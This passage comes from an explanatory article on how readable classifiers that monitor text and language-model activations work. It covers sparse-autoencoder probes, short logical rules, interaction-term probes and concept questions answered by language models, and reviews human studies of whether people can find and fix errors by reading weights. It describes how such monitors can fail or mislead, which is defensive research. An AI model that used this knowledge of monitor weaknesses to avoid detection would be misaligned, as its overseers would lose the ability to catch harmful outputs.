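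To check whether predictions relied on the concepts, the researchers switched off the concepts that most supported a prediction and compared the effect with switching off the same number at random. On detecting toxic comments, their model's accuracy was close to an ordinary network's, and its predictions changed in response to these interventions. But this test doesn't show whether a concept means what its label says, because switching off "sports" in the example above would change the monitor's score whether or not the variable contained information about gender.

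### Labelled features inside a language model

Most monitors that read a language model's internal state have no concept layer, and the numbers a linear probe adds up have no names. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to replace these numbers with readable features. It converts the internal numbers for each token into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and is trained to reconstruct the original numbers from them. People or language models then label each feature by looking at texts that activate it. An SAE probe is a linear classifier over these features, so a reviewer sees each feature's contribution with a label such as "promotional offers".

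*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) gave some reason to expect that probes on features with a single meaning each would be accurate as well as readable. But its sparse autoencoder (SAE) kept only 64 active features per token and set the rest to zero, which destroys some information that a probe on the original activations would keep.

In the broadest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 datasets. The probes did worse on average than logistic regression on the model's original activations in every setting, and ordinary methods provided many of the same insights into the data. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports the opposite. It summed each feature's activity over the text and converted the totals to yes/no values. Classifiers trained on these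 values beat both word counts and probes on the original activations in most tasks. The way a probe combines tokens may explain part of the disagreement, since a probe that reads only the last token can miss features that were active earlier.

Another problem is that the features depend on the particular SAE. Madsen and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs trained from different random starting points produced different sets of features. In the same work, SAEs with random components matched fully trained ones on some standard tests, including probes that use only a few features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tested classifiers that used only one SAE feature or the best 50, and found that SAE size affected their accuracy in complex ways that varied between datasets.

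If a company retrains the SAE after auditing its monitor, the features on the old list may no longer exist, and an auditor has to start again. Steerling-8B avoids part of this problem because its developers fixed the list of named concepts before training. The names stay the same in a new training run, but the information each name represents may change.

### Short logical rules instead of long sums

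Even with good labels, an SAE probe can be hard to read because it uses so many features. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) replace the sum of these features with a short logical rule. They argue that a decision with many contributions is difficult to summarise, and that a sum can't express some combinations, such as an alarm when exactly one of two concepts is present.

GateWatch first converts each SAE feature into yes/no values that record whether it was active on the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. In one example, the message "Get your free prize" sets off a spam alarm because an "offer" feature is active somewhere in it and a "personal address" feature is not active on its last word. "Thanks, John" ends with a name and raises no alarm.

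The program keeps the yes/no values whose frequency differs most between the two classes. It then builds rules from AND, OR, NOT and "exactly one of" in three ways:

- It fits a logistic regression, rounds the weights to whole numbers, and uses chip-design software to convert the result into logic gates, which each combine two yes/no values. It then removes the gates that matter least.
- It searches directly for short formulas that fit the training data.
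- It trains a network whose units gradually settle into logic gates.

Spanioli and David tested rules of up to five gates on 24 classification tasks, using internal numbers from Gemma-2-9B. The table compares rules from the direct search, which did best on average, with two probes.

| Classifier | What it reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Layer 20, last token | 83.76% |
| Full SAE probe | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
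| GateWatch | All 42 layers, all tokens | 80.49% |
| GateWatch | All 42 layers, last token | 78.54% |
| GateWatch | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |

With access to every layer and token, GateWatch came within 1.17 points of the full SAE probe. It used 3.8 features on average, while the SAE probe used about 265 of the 16,384 available. GateWatch matched or beat the probe on 10 tasks, and the average difference was small enough to be due to chance. But when both read the same layer and token, GateWatch trailed by 7.64 points. So short rules lose a good deal of accuracy, and GateWatch recovers most of it by drawing on more layers and tokens. A fairer test would give the SAE probe the same access.

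GateWatch's logic made almost no difference to accuracy. Spanioli and David also trained ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression, on the same few features selected by GateWatch, and these scored between 80.39% and 80.61%. An additive monitor with four features would therefore have been about as accurate, and four contributions are easy to read. This answers the first objection, which applies only to long sums.

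The second objection is correct in principle, as the example of "never" and "skip" showed. But GateWatch's way of choosing features could miss that case too. In the four sentences about tablets, "never" and "skip" each occur in one right sentence and one dangerous one. Each word is equally common in both classes, so a program that ranks features one at a time would give both words the lowest possible rank. Spanioli and David acknowledge that their method may overlook useful combinations.

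GateWatch did worst on tasks where the answer depended on how two pieces of text relate. It beat the SAE probe by an average of 2.57 points on 13 tasks about content, such as spotting spam or sentiment, but trailed it by 5.58 points on 11 tasks about relationships, such as recognising a paraphrase. A short list of features can also make different texts look identical. In an earlier experiment on recognising sad tweets, 95% of the examples had the same eight yes/no values as some example with the opposite label, so no classifier using only those values, additive or not, could label both correctly.

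A reader may also be able to follow every step of a rule without learning from the labels why it works. One rule classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical with 80.0% accuracy, compared with 75.7% for the SAE probe, yet the labels of two of its features mention financial performance and legal terms. Another rule, which classifies whether a sentence answers a question, uses features labelled as intellectual property, social activism and crisis terminology, among others. Either these labels are wrong or the features happen to correlate with the answer. Spanioli and David note that language models wrote the labels, which are sometimes vague and occasionally wrong.

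With 1,000 GateWatch rules running at once, the language model kept 97% to 98% of its normal speed. A company could therefore use a separate short rule for each kind of harm. However, the accuracy tests used standard datasets rather than real monitoring traffic.

### Sums with interaction terms

Another way to deal with combinations is to keep the sum and add terms for them. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, call their version a truncated polynomial classifier. If z₁, z₂ and so on are a language model's internal numbers, averaged over the tokens of a prompt, the score is

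s = w₀ + (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …) + (w₁₂z₁z₂ + w₁₃z₁z₃ + …) + …

The first bracket is an ordinary linear probe. The second contains pairwise interactions (and squares, left out here), and later brackets contain products of three or more numbers. Oldfield and colleagues train the brackets in order, freezing each before they add the next, so the monitor can stop after any bracket. It computes only the linear probe for a clear case, and adds the interactions if the probability is still close to 0.5.

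The method was tested on harmful prompts with four language models of up to 30 billion parameters. For some models and categories of harm, the added terms improved accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe and up to 6% over small neural networks of the same size. The typical gain may be much smaller.

The formula gives an exact amount for every combination, but the amounts are hard to use. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 internal numbers per token, which form about 6.4 million pairs. To keep the number of weights manageable, Oldfield and colleagues replace the separate pair weights with a short sum of squares:

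λ₁(z · u₁)² + λ₂(z · u₂)² + …

This formula has far fewer terms, but each learned direction u mixes all the internal numbers, so a reviewer can see that a direction raised the score without having a name for it. The method therefore addresses what a sum can express but does not solve the labelling problem. Applying the same formula to a few labelled features would produce pairs that a person could read, provided the labels were right.

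### Questions that a language model answers

A developer can also start with the label and have a language model produce the feature. The developer writes questions such as "Does this text tell the reader to change a dose?" and "Does it discourage seeing a doctor?" A language model answers each with a number from 0 to 1, and an additive classifier learns a weight for each answer. Text bottleneck models, which Ranjbar and colleagues describe as an earlier approach to text classification, work similarly, although language models often also propose the concepts.

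Unlike an SAE feature, such a question has a definite meaning before any training. Anyone can read the text, answer the question and compare answers. A pharmacist who disagrees with a score can say exactly what is wrong with it, but couldn't do that for an unlabelled direction.

The score still comes from an opaque network and may not reflect the question as written. If a text sounds reckless overall, the language model might be more likely to answer that it changes a dose. This would be another case of concept leakage, with the overall impression affecting a specific answer. Asking all the questions in one prompt could make it worse, because earlier answers may influence later ones. Asking them separately takes more computation, since 50 questions about each of a million texts would require 50 million answers. Sun and colleagues avoided this much computation in CB-LLM by embedding each text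 and each concept once and comparing the embeddings, but similarity to a concept is a cruder measure than an answer to a question.

A language model wrote the original tags for Steerling-8B, and another program learned to assign the resulting concepts to new passages. A language model then judged 4.93 million of these assignments on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.94. Madsen and colleagues counted a score of 2 or more as a success, meaning that the concept was at least minimally present. That threshold may be good enough for training on a trillion tokens, but it is lenient for a monitor whose alarm might depend on one concept. People rated only small samples of 50 passages at two earlier stages. Their ratings were about 0.4 points higher than the language model's, which suggests that the model's scores weren't too high overall but is little evidence about any particular concept.

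Using one language model to check another also has a weakness, since both may misread the same text in the same way. People can check a short list of questions themselves. If the model answers a question wrongly at least 5% of the time, the chance that 59 randomly chosen answers are all correct is below 5%, by the same calculation as for alarm thresholds. Checking 59 answers for each of 50 questions means reading 2,950 answers, which a small team could do. For 33,732 concepts, it would mean reading about two million. The checkers would also need to check texts where the right answer is "yes" separately, because a model that always answered "no" would easily pass on a rare harm. They would have to repeat the work whenever the developer replaced the language model that answers the questions.

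## Whether people can find and correct errors by reading additive scores

Exact contributions with accurate labels don't help if reviewers draw the wrong conclusions from them. A reviewer must predict what the monitor would do with a slightly different text, notice when a number looks wrong, and know what to change. Several experiments have tested how well people do these tasks, though mostly with models far smaller than a text monitor.

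### Predicting how a score will change

People usually think in probabilities, not on the logit scale. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues) gives the example of Alice, whose risk is 10%, and Bob, whose risk is 25%. A feature with a weight of 1.61 multiplies the odds by five for both of them. This raises Alice's risk to 36% and Bob's to 63%. Only Bob's risk exceeds 50%, and neither of them could easily tell that from the weight.

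Their remedy is to replace the S-shaped link between the sum s and the probability with straight lines:

P = 0.5 + s / 5.2, cut off at 0 and 1

In the worked example about dangerous medical advice, "double the dose" contributed 1.9 to a sum of 1.0. On the new scale, the phrase adds 1.9 / 5.2, or 0.37, to the probability of any text that stays within the cut-offs. Deleting it from the example lowers the probability from 0.69 to 0.33, compared with 0.73 to 0.29 under the original formula.

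Dervovic and colleagues sent a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their employer, JP Morgan, and analysed the answers of 36. Participants saw the weights of a two-feature logistic model and of its straight-line version, but were not told what kind of model either was. After three training scenarios, they were given six more in which one feature changed, and predicted whether each model's output would rise or fall and by roughly how much.

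Most people got the direction of the change right with both models, but the success rate was 3 to 16 percentage points higher with the straight-line version (95% confidence interval). For the size of the change, the advantage was 23 to 50 points, and the most common answer for the logistic model was "don't know". Dervovic and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues of how data scientists use interpretability tools as earlier evidence that experts also misread explanations.

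The test put the logistic model at a disadvantage, because participants had to guess its formula from a few examples, whereas a monitor's display could calculate the new probability. A reviewer who only wants to know whether an alarm depends on one phrase doesn't need probabilities. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a sum of zero, so the reviewer only has to see whether the sum falls below zero without the phrase, as it does in 1.0 − 1.9. The straight-line version also has a drawback for monitors of rare harms. It rounds every probability above about 93% up to 1, so reviewers could no longer use the probability to rank a text at 99.9% above one at 95%.

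### Noticing that the model is wrong

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing a model's weights helps people catch its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices using a linear model, so they had no link function to interpret.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to see a model with two features or eight, with its weights visible or hidden, or to work without a model. Everyone who had a model saw the same predictions. After practicing on ten apartments, they judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

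People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. People who could see the weights were also less likely to correct the two inflated prices. The second experiment, which used lower prices typical of the whole United States, had similar results.

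Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from noticing unusual apartments. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. A later analysis of the first two experiments found that people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices.

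These participants were members of the public pricing apartments. Nobody asked them to look for faults in the weights, which is what the pneumonia researchers did when they found the asthma rule. The results are therefore more relevant to reviewers working through a queue of alarms than to auditors studying a rule before deployment. The results suggest that reviewers should judge a text before seeing its contributions, and that the display should highlight unusual texts, such as those full of words the monitor has no weight for.

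### Preferring the explanation that looks right

In *ToxCCIn*, Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of model for text moderation, logistic regression over one- and two-word phrases and a version of BERT that scores every token for toxicity and uses the highest score for the whole post. They trained the BERT model partly on words that people had marked as toxic.

Annotators compared the three highest-scoring words from BERT and from logistic regression for each of 637 toxic or offensive posts. They chose the better explanation without knowing which model had produced which list, and agreed with each other in 78% of cases. In these cases, excluding posts that both annotators considered harmless, they preferred BERT's words for 53.7% of posts and logistic regression's for 24.0%, and had no preference for the rest.

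According to Xiang and colleagues, logistic regression often picked words that were frequent in toxic posts but harmless in the post being classified, including the names of groups of people. It also had some successes, such as marking "coward" and "clown" as insults in a post where BERT had rated both harmless.

The study measured which words people found convincing, not whether the words helped anyone predict a model's decisions or find its errors. As in the tests of the safety filter LEG, an explanation that correctly showed a model reacting to the wrong word would have scored badly. The comparison also favoured BERT, because it had been trained to pick words that people would pick and because a single word fully determines its score, whereas three words account for only part of a logistic regression's sum.

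### Equally accurate weights that tell different stories

A reader who finds a strange weight can't be sure that retraining would produce it again. Suppose the words "insulin" and "glucose" always occur together in the training texts, and the best fit requires their weights to sum to −1.5. The monitor could give "insulin" −1.5 and "glucose" 0, or −0.75 each, or +0.5 and −2.0. All three versions score every training text identically. A reader would conclude from the first that "insulin" makes a text look safe, and from the third that it makes a text look dangerous. The versions differ only on texts that contain one word without the other, and the training data has no such texts.

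The training method determines the split instead. A common method penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours an even split because 0.75² + 0.75² is half of 1.5². A greedy method, which always adjusts the weight of the most useful feature first, may put all the weight on one word.

Chang and colleagues found that additive models with nearly equal AUROCs showed different effects for the same features in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, even though the features were only partly correlated. Race had almost no effect in a greedy version of the explainable boosting machine (AUROC 0.745) but a strong effect in a model with smooth curves (0.743). The length of a defendant's stay in jail had no effect in a third model (0.742), while predicted risk rose steeply with it in the smooth model.

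Chang and colleagues warn that racial bias can go unseen in a greedy model, because the model may assign the effect of race to correlated features such as postcode. They recommend methods that spread an effect over all the features that carry it. In a text monitor, however, an effect spread over many related words is hard to notice. A developer could instead train several monitors with different methods and different samples of the data, then trust a weight only if it is similar in most of them.

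### The same predictions with different graphs

A monitor that sorts texts into several classes, such as "harmless", "dangerous dosage" and "scam", has a separate sum for each class. If F₁ to F_K are the sums for K classes, the probability of class k is

P(k) = e^(F_k) / (e^(F₁) + e^(F₂) + … + e^(F_K))

Adding the same amount g to every sum multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by e^g, which cancels. The amount can depend on a feature's value, so a developer could choose any curve and add it to that feature's graph for every class without changing any prediction. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* demonstrates this with six small models that make identical predictions, although their curves variously rise, fall and oscillate.

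The table shows two sets of contributions for the word "guaranteed" in an invented monitor. Subtracting 2 from each number in the first set gives the second. The probabilities are for a text whose three sums are equal before the word is added.

| | Harmless | Dangerous dosage | Scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of contributions | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| Second set of contributions | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Probability without the word | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
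| Probability with the word | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The word reduces the probability of "dangerous dosage" to a third of what it was, but a reader of the first row would think the word raises it.

*Axiomatic Interpretability* proposes shifting the curves, without changing the predictions, so that each curve rises where the probability of its class rises on average. It chooses the smoothest curves that do this. The paper tests the method on records of almost four million American births, with twelve outcomes: survival, ten specific causes of death, and all other causes. In the usual display, which fixes the curve for survival at zero, the curves for all causes of death fell as birth weight rose to 3,000 grams. A medical expert found this misleading and asked why the risk didn't differ more by cause. The shifted curves showed that the smallest babies were more likely to die of many causes,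 such as respiratory distress, but less likely to die in accidents.

The correction holds only on average. In the invented monitor, for example, if a text is 98% likely to be harmless without "guaranteed", adding the word raises the probability of "dangerous dosage" from 1% to about 2%. A developer can avoid the problem by building a separate two-class monitor for each kind of harm. Each monitor then has one sum and one graph per feature.

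### More weights than anyone can read

The apartment experiments suggest that even eight visible weights can be too many. The detector of machine-written fiction had 30,302 weights. Reading each one once, at five seconds per weight, would take 42 hours, and the reader would still have to remember related words well enough to compare their weights.

Showing only the largest contributions keeps the list manageable but can hide most of the score. If 100 ordinary words each contribute 0.02, they add 2.0 to the score, more than "double the dose" adds, yet none of them would appear in the top ten. A display can at least include a line with the combined contribution of the words it leaves out. If that line is larger than the top few entries, the reviewer knows that the highlighted words don't explain the alarm.

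Auditors could also group related words, such as all the words about diabetes, and check each group's total score in typical texts. This would reveal an effect spread thinly over many words. But someone has to choose the groups, and an auditor who doesn't think of diabetes won't group those words.

### Errors that readers have found

Readers have nonetheless found faults in additive models. Chang and colleagues trained several on records of intensive-care patients, and the EBM's curve for a measure of blood oxygen showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. Hospitals usually don't take this measurement in healthier patients, and somebody had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these levels. A GAM with smooth curves showed neither pattern, so readers could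 find these faults only in some kinds of GAM.

Some apparent faults are false alarms. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the EBM still learned a jump at 225. A reader would probably have invented a medical reason for it. An odd shape or weight is a reason to check the data, but it doesn't prove that there is an error.

The clearest examples in text are words for groups of people. A group's name is not an insult, so even a reader with no technical training can see that a large positive weight on it in a toxicity classifier is suspicious. Xiang and colleagues also cite earlier findings that classifiers treat slurs common in African American English as strong evidence of toxicity, even when speakers use them harmlessly among themselves.

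Reading token scores can expose a similar fault in a neural model, but explaining the fault takes experiments. Xiang and colleagues' BERT model flagged a harmless sentence about a suspect described as a "brown" man, and its token scores showed that "brown" was the reason. The score for "brown" fell from 0.53 to 0.14 when the researchers replaced "suspect" with "mom", and rose to 0.97 when they replaced it with "scammer".

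Spanioli and David report that GateWatch's short logical rules reveal shortcuts in datasets, but they don't name one. Two of their results suggest possible examples. On a set of real and fake news articles, a rule of at most five gates classified all 2,095 test articles correctly. Five gates can't check facts, so the articles probably differ in some superficial way, such as their format or source. A rule for spam relies partly on features labelled as insurance offers and online lending, so it might miss spam about undelivered parcels. Both explanations are guesses, but a developer could test them within minutes. Spanioli and David did not examine whether practitioners understand the rules better than a list of a linear probe's largest weights.

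### Correcting one word

Finding a wrong weight is easier than correcting it. Suppose the company whose pharmacist corrected answers about insulin has 9,200 answers in its logs.

| Words in the answer | Answers | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Neither "insulin" nor "glucose" | 8,000 | 1,600 (20%) |
| "Glucose" only | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| "Insulin" only | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Both | 800 | 40 (5%) |

A logistic regression fits these numbers exactly. The constant is log(0.20 / 0.80), or −1.39, and the weight for "insulin" is log(0.05 / 0.95) + 1.39, or −1.56. The weight for "glucose" is 0 because the word makes no difference once the presence or absence of "insulin" is accounted for.

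An auditor who notices the −1.56 could delete that term and leave everything else unchanged. An answer with both words would then get the same 20% as any other answer, which is a reasonable estimate if uncorrected insulin answers are about as dangerous as the rest.

The other option is to delete the term and refit the monitor to the same logs. Of the 1,000 answers with "glucose", 80 (8%) are dangerous, compared with 1,610 (19.6%) of the 8,200 without it. The new weight for "glucose" is therefore log(0.08 / 0.92) − log(0.196 / 0.804), which is −1.03. "Glucose" had no effect before the deletion, and now it has about two thirds of the deleted term's effect.

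| Correction | Weight of "insulin" | Weight of "glucose" | Estimated danger of an answer with both words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.56 | 0 | 5% |
| Delete "insulin", keep the rest | – | 0 | 20% |
| Delete "insulin" and refit | – | −1.03 | 8% |

The refitted monitor looks better because the suspicious word is gone, but it makes almost the same mistake. It also fits the logs better than the monitor whose term was deleted without refitting, so it would score higher in a test on more logs of the same kind, even though refitting is the wrong correction.

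Keeping the other weights works here only because the training method had put the whole effect on "insulin". If the two words had always occurred together and the method had split the −1.56 evenly, deleting "insulin" would leave −0.78 on "glucose", and an answer with both words would get about 10%. The auditor would then have to search for every word that shares the effect. The safest correction is to have the pharmacist grade a sample of uncorrected answers and retrain on those.

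Deleting a term can also worsen predictions more for some groups than for others. When Chang and colleagues removed race from the EBM on the COMPAS data and refitted it, the model's average loss, a measure of how badly its probabilities fit the outcomes, rose by only 0.1%. For the 31 Asian defendants, it rose by 6%. With so few people, this could be chance, but in a larger dataset on incomes, removing sex raised the loss by 2.3% overall and by 5.8% for women. So after deleting a word from a monitor, a developer should check its errors separately for each group or subject the word concerned.

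### Measuring whether decisions improve

None of the human experiments described so far measured whether contributions led to better decisions about monitored text. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose judging every explanation by whether it improves decisions. They cite a 2024 analysis of 370 studies of people who made decisions with AI assistance. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions.

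The test begins by defining a decision: what the person can do, what the truth might be, and how good or bad each combination is. Guo and colleagues then calculate three values:

- The theoretic value is how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with the case's details than by always taking the one action that is best on average.
- The human-complementary value is how much of this gain people's unaided decisions leave unused.
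- The behavioural value is how much better people actually do with the explanation than without it, measured by assigning it at random.

They also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who has the text and the model's prediction, because a program calculated the explanation from those. An explanation can only help people use information they already have. If reviewers already judge nearly every text correctly, even a perfect display can't help much.

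Guo and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments on text. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and did poorly without help. Highlighting words according to LIME scores raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than which words were highlighted. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points, as one might expect, since the explanations added little to what people already knew.

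In a third demonstration, which is closer to auditing, the task was to tell from sparse autoencoder features whether a model had trained on toxic comments. An ideal decision-maker needed only the top three features to get nearly all the available benefit. The language model Qwen3-14B, standing in for people, made the actual decisions. Its decisions improved by 2 points with three features and 4 points with five.

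To apply the test to a monitor, a company would first have to set a penalty for each kind of mistake. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 alarms, 83 of them for harmful texts, and either block or release each text. The penalty is 10 points for releasing a harmful text and 1 point for blocking a harmless one. The results in this table are invented.

| Basis for the decision | Harmful texts released | Harmless texts blocked | Cost |
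|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 83 | 0 | 830 |
| Reviewers read the text | 23 | 50 | 280 |
| Reviewers read the text and the contributions | 17 | 60 | 230 |
| Ideal decisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The theoretic value is 830 points. Reviewers who read only the text leave 280 of these unused, and they recover 50 of the 280 when they also see the contributions. But if both kinds of mistake carried a penalty of 1 point, showing the contributions would raise the total penalty from 73 to 77. The company therefore has to set the penalties before it sees the results.

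It also needs experts to establish which texts are harmful, and it has to choose at random which reviewers see the contributions. A third group should see the contributions shuffled among the words, since random highlighting helped almost as much as real highlighting in the hotel experiment. Each group would have to judge about 550 harmful texts to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 66 harmful texts blocked out of 83, even if all the judgements were independent. At the rate in the example, that means about 6,600 alarms per group, though the company could reduce this number by adding extra harmful texts to the test.

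An experiment on alarms can't show whether contributions help auditors correct the rule or find harmful texts that the monitor never flags. To test this, the company could plant errors, such as a negative weight on "insulin", in copies of a monitor and give auditors a fixed time to repair the copies. Some auditors would read the weights, while others could only run the monitor on texts of their choice. The company would then compare how many harmful texts each repaired monitor misses in a fresh sample graded by experts.
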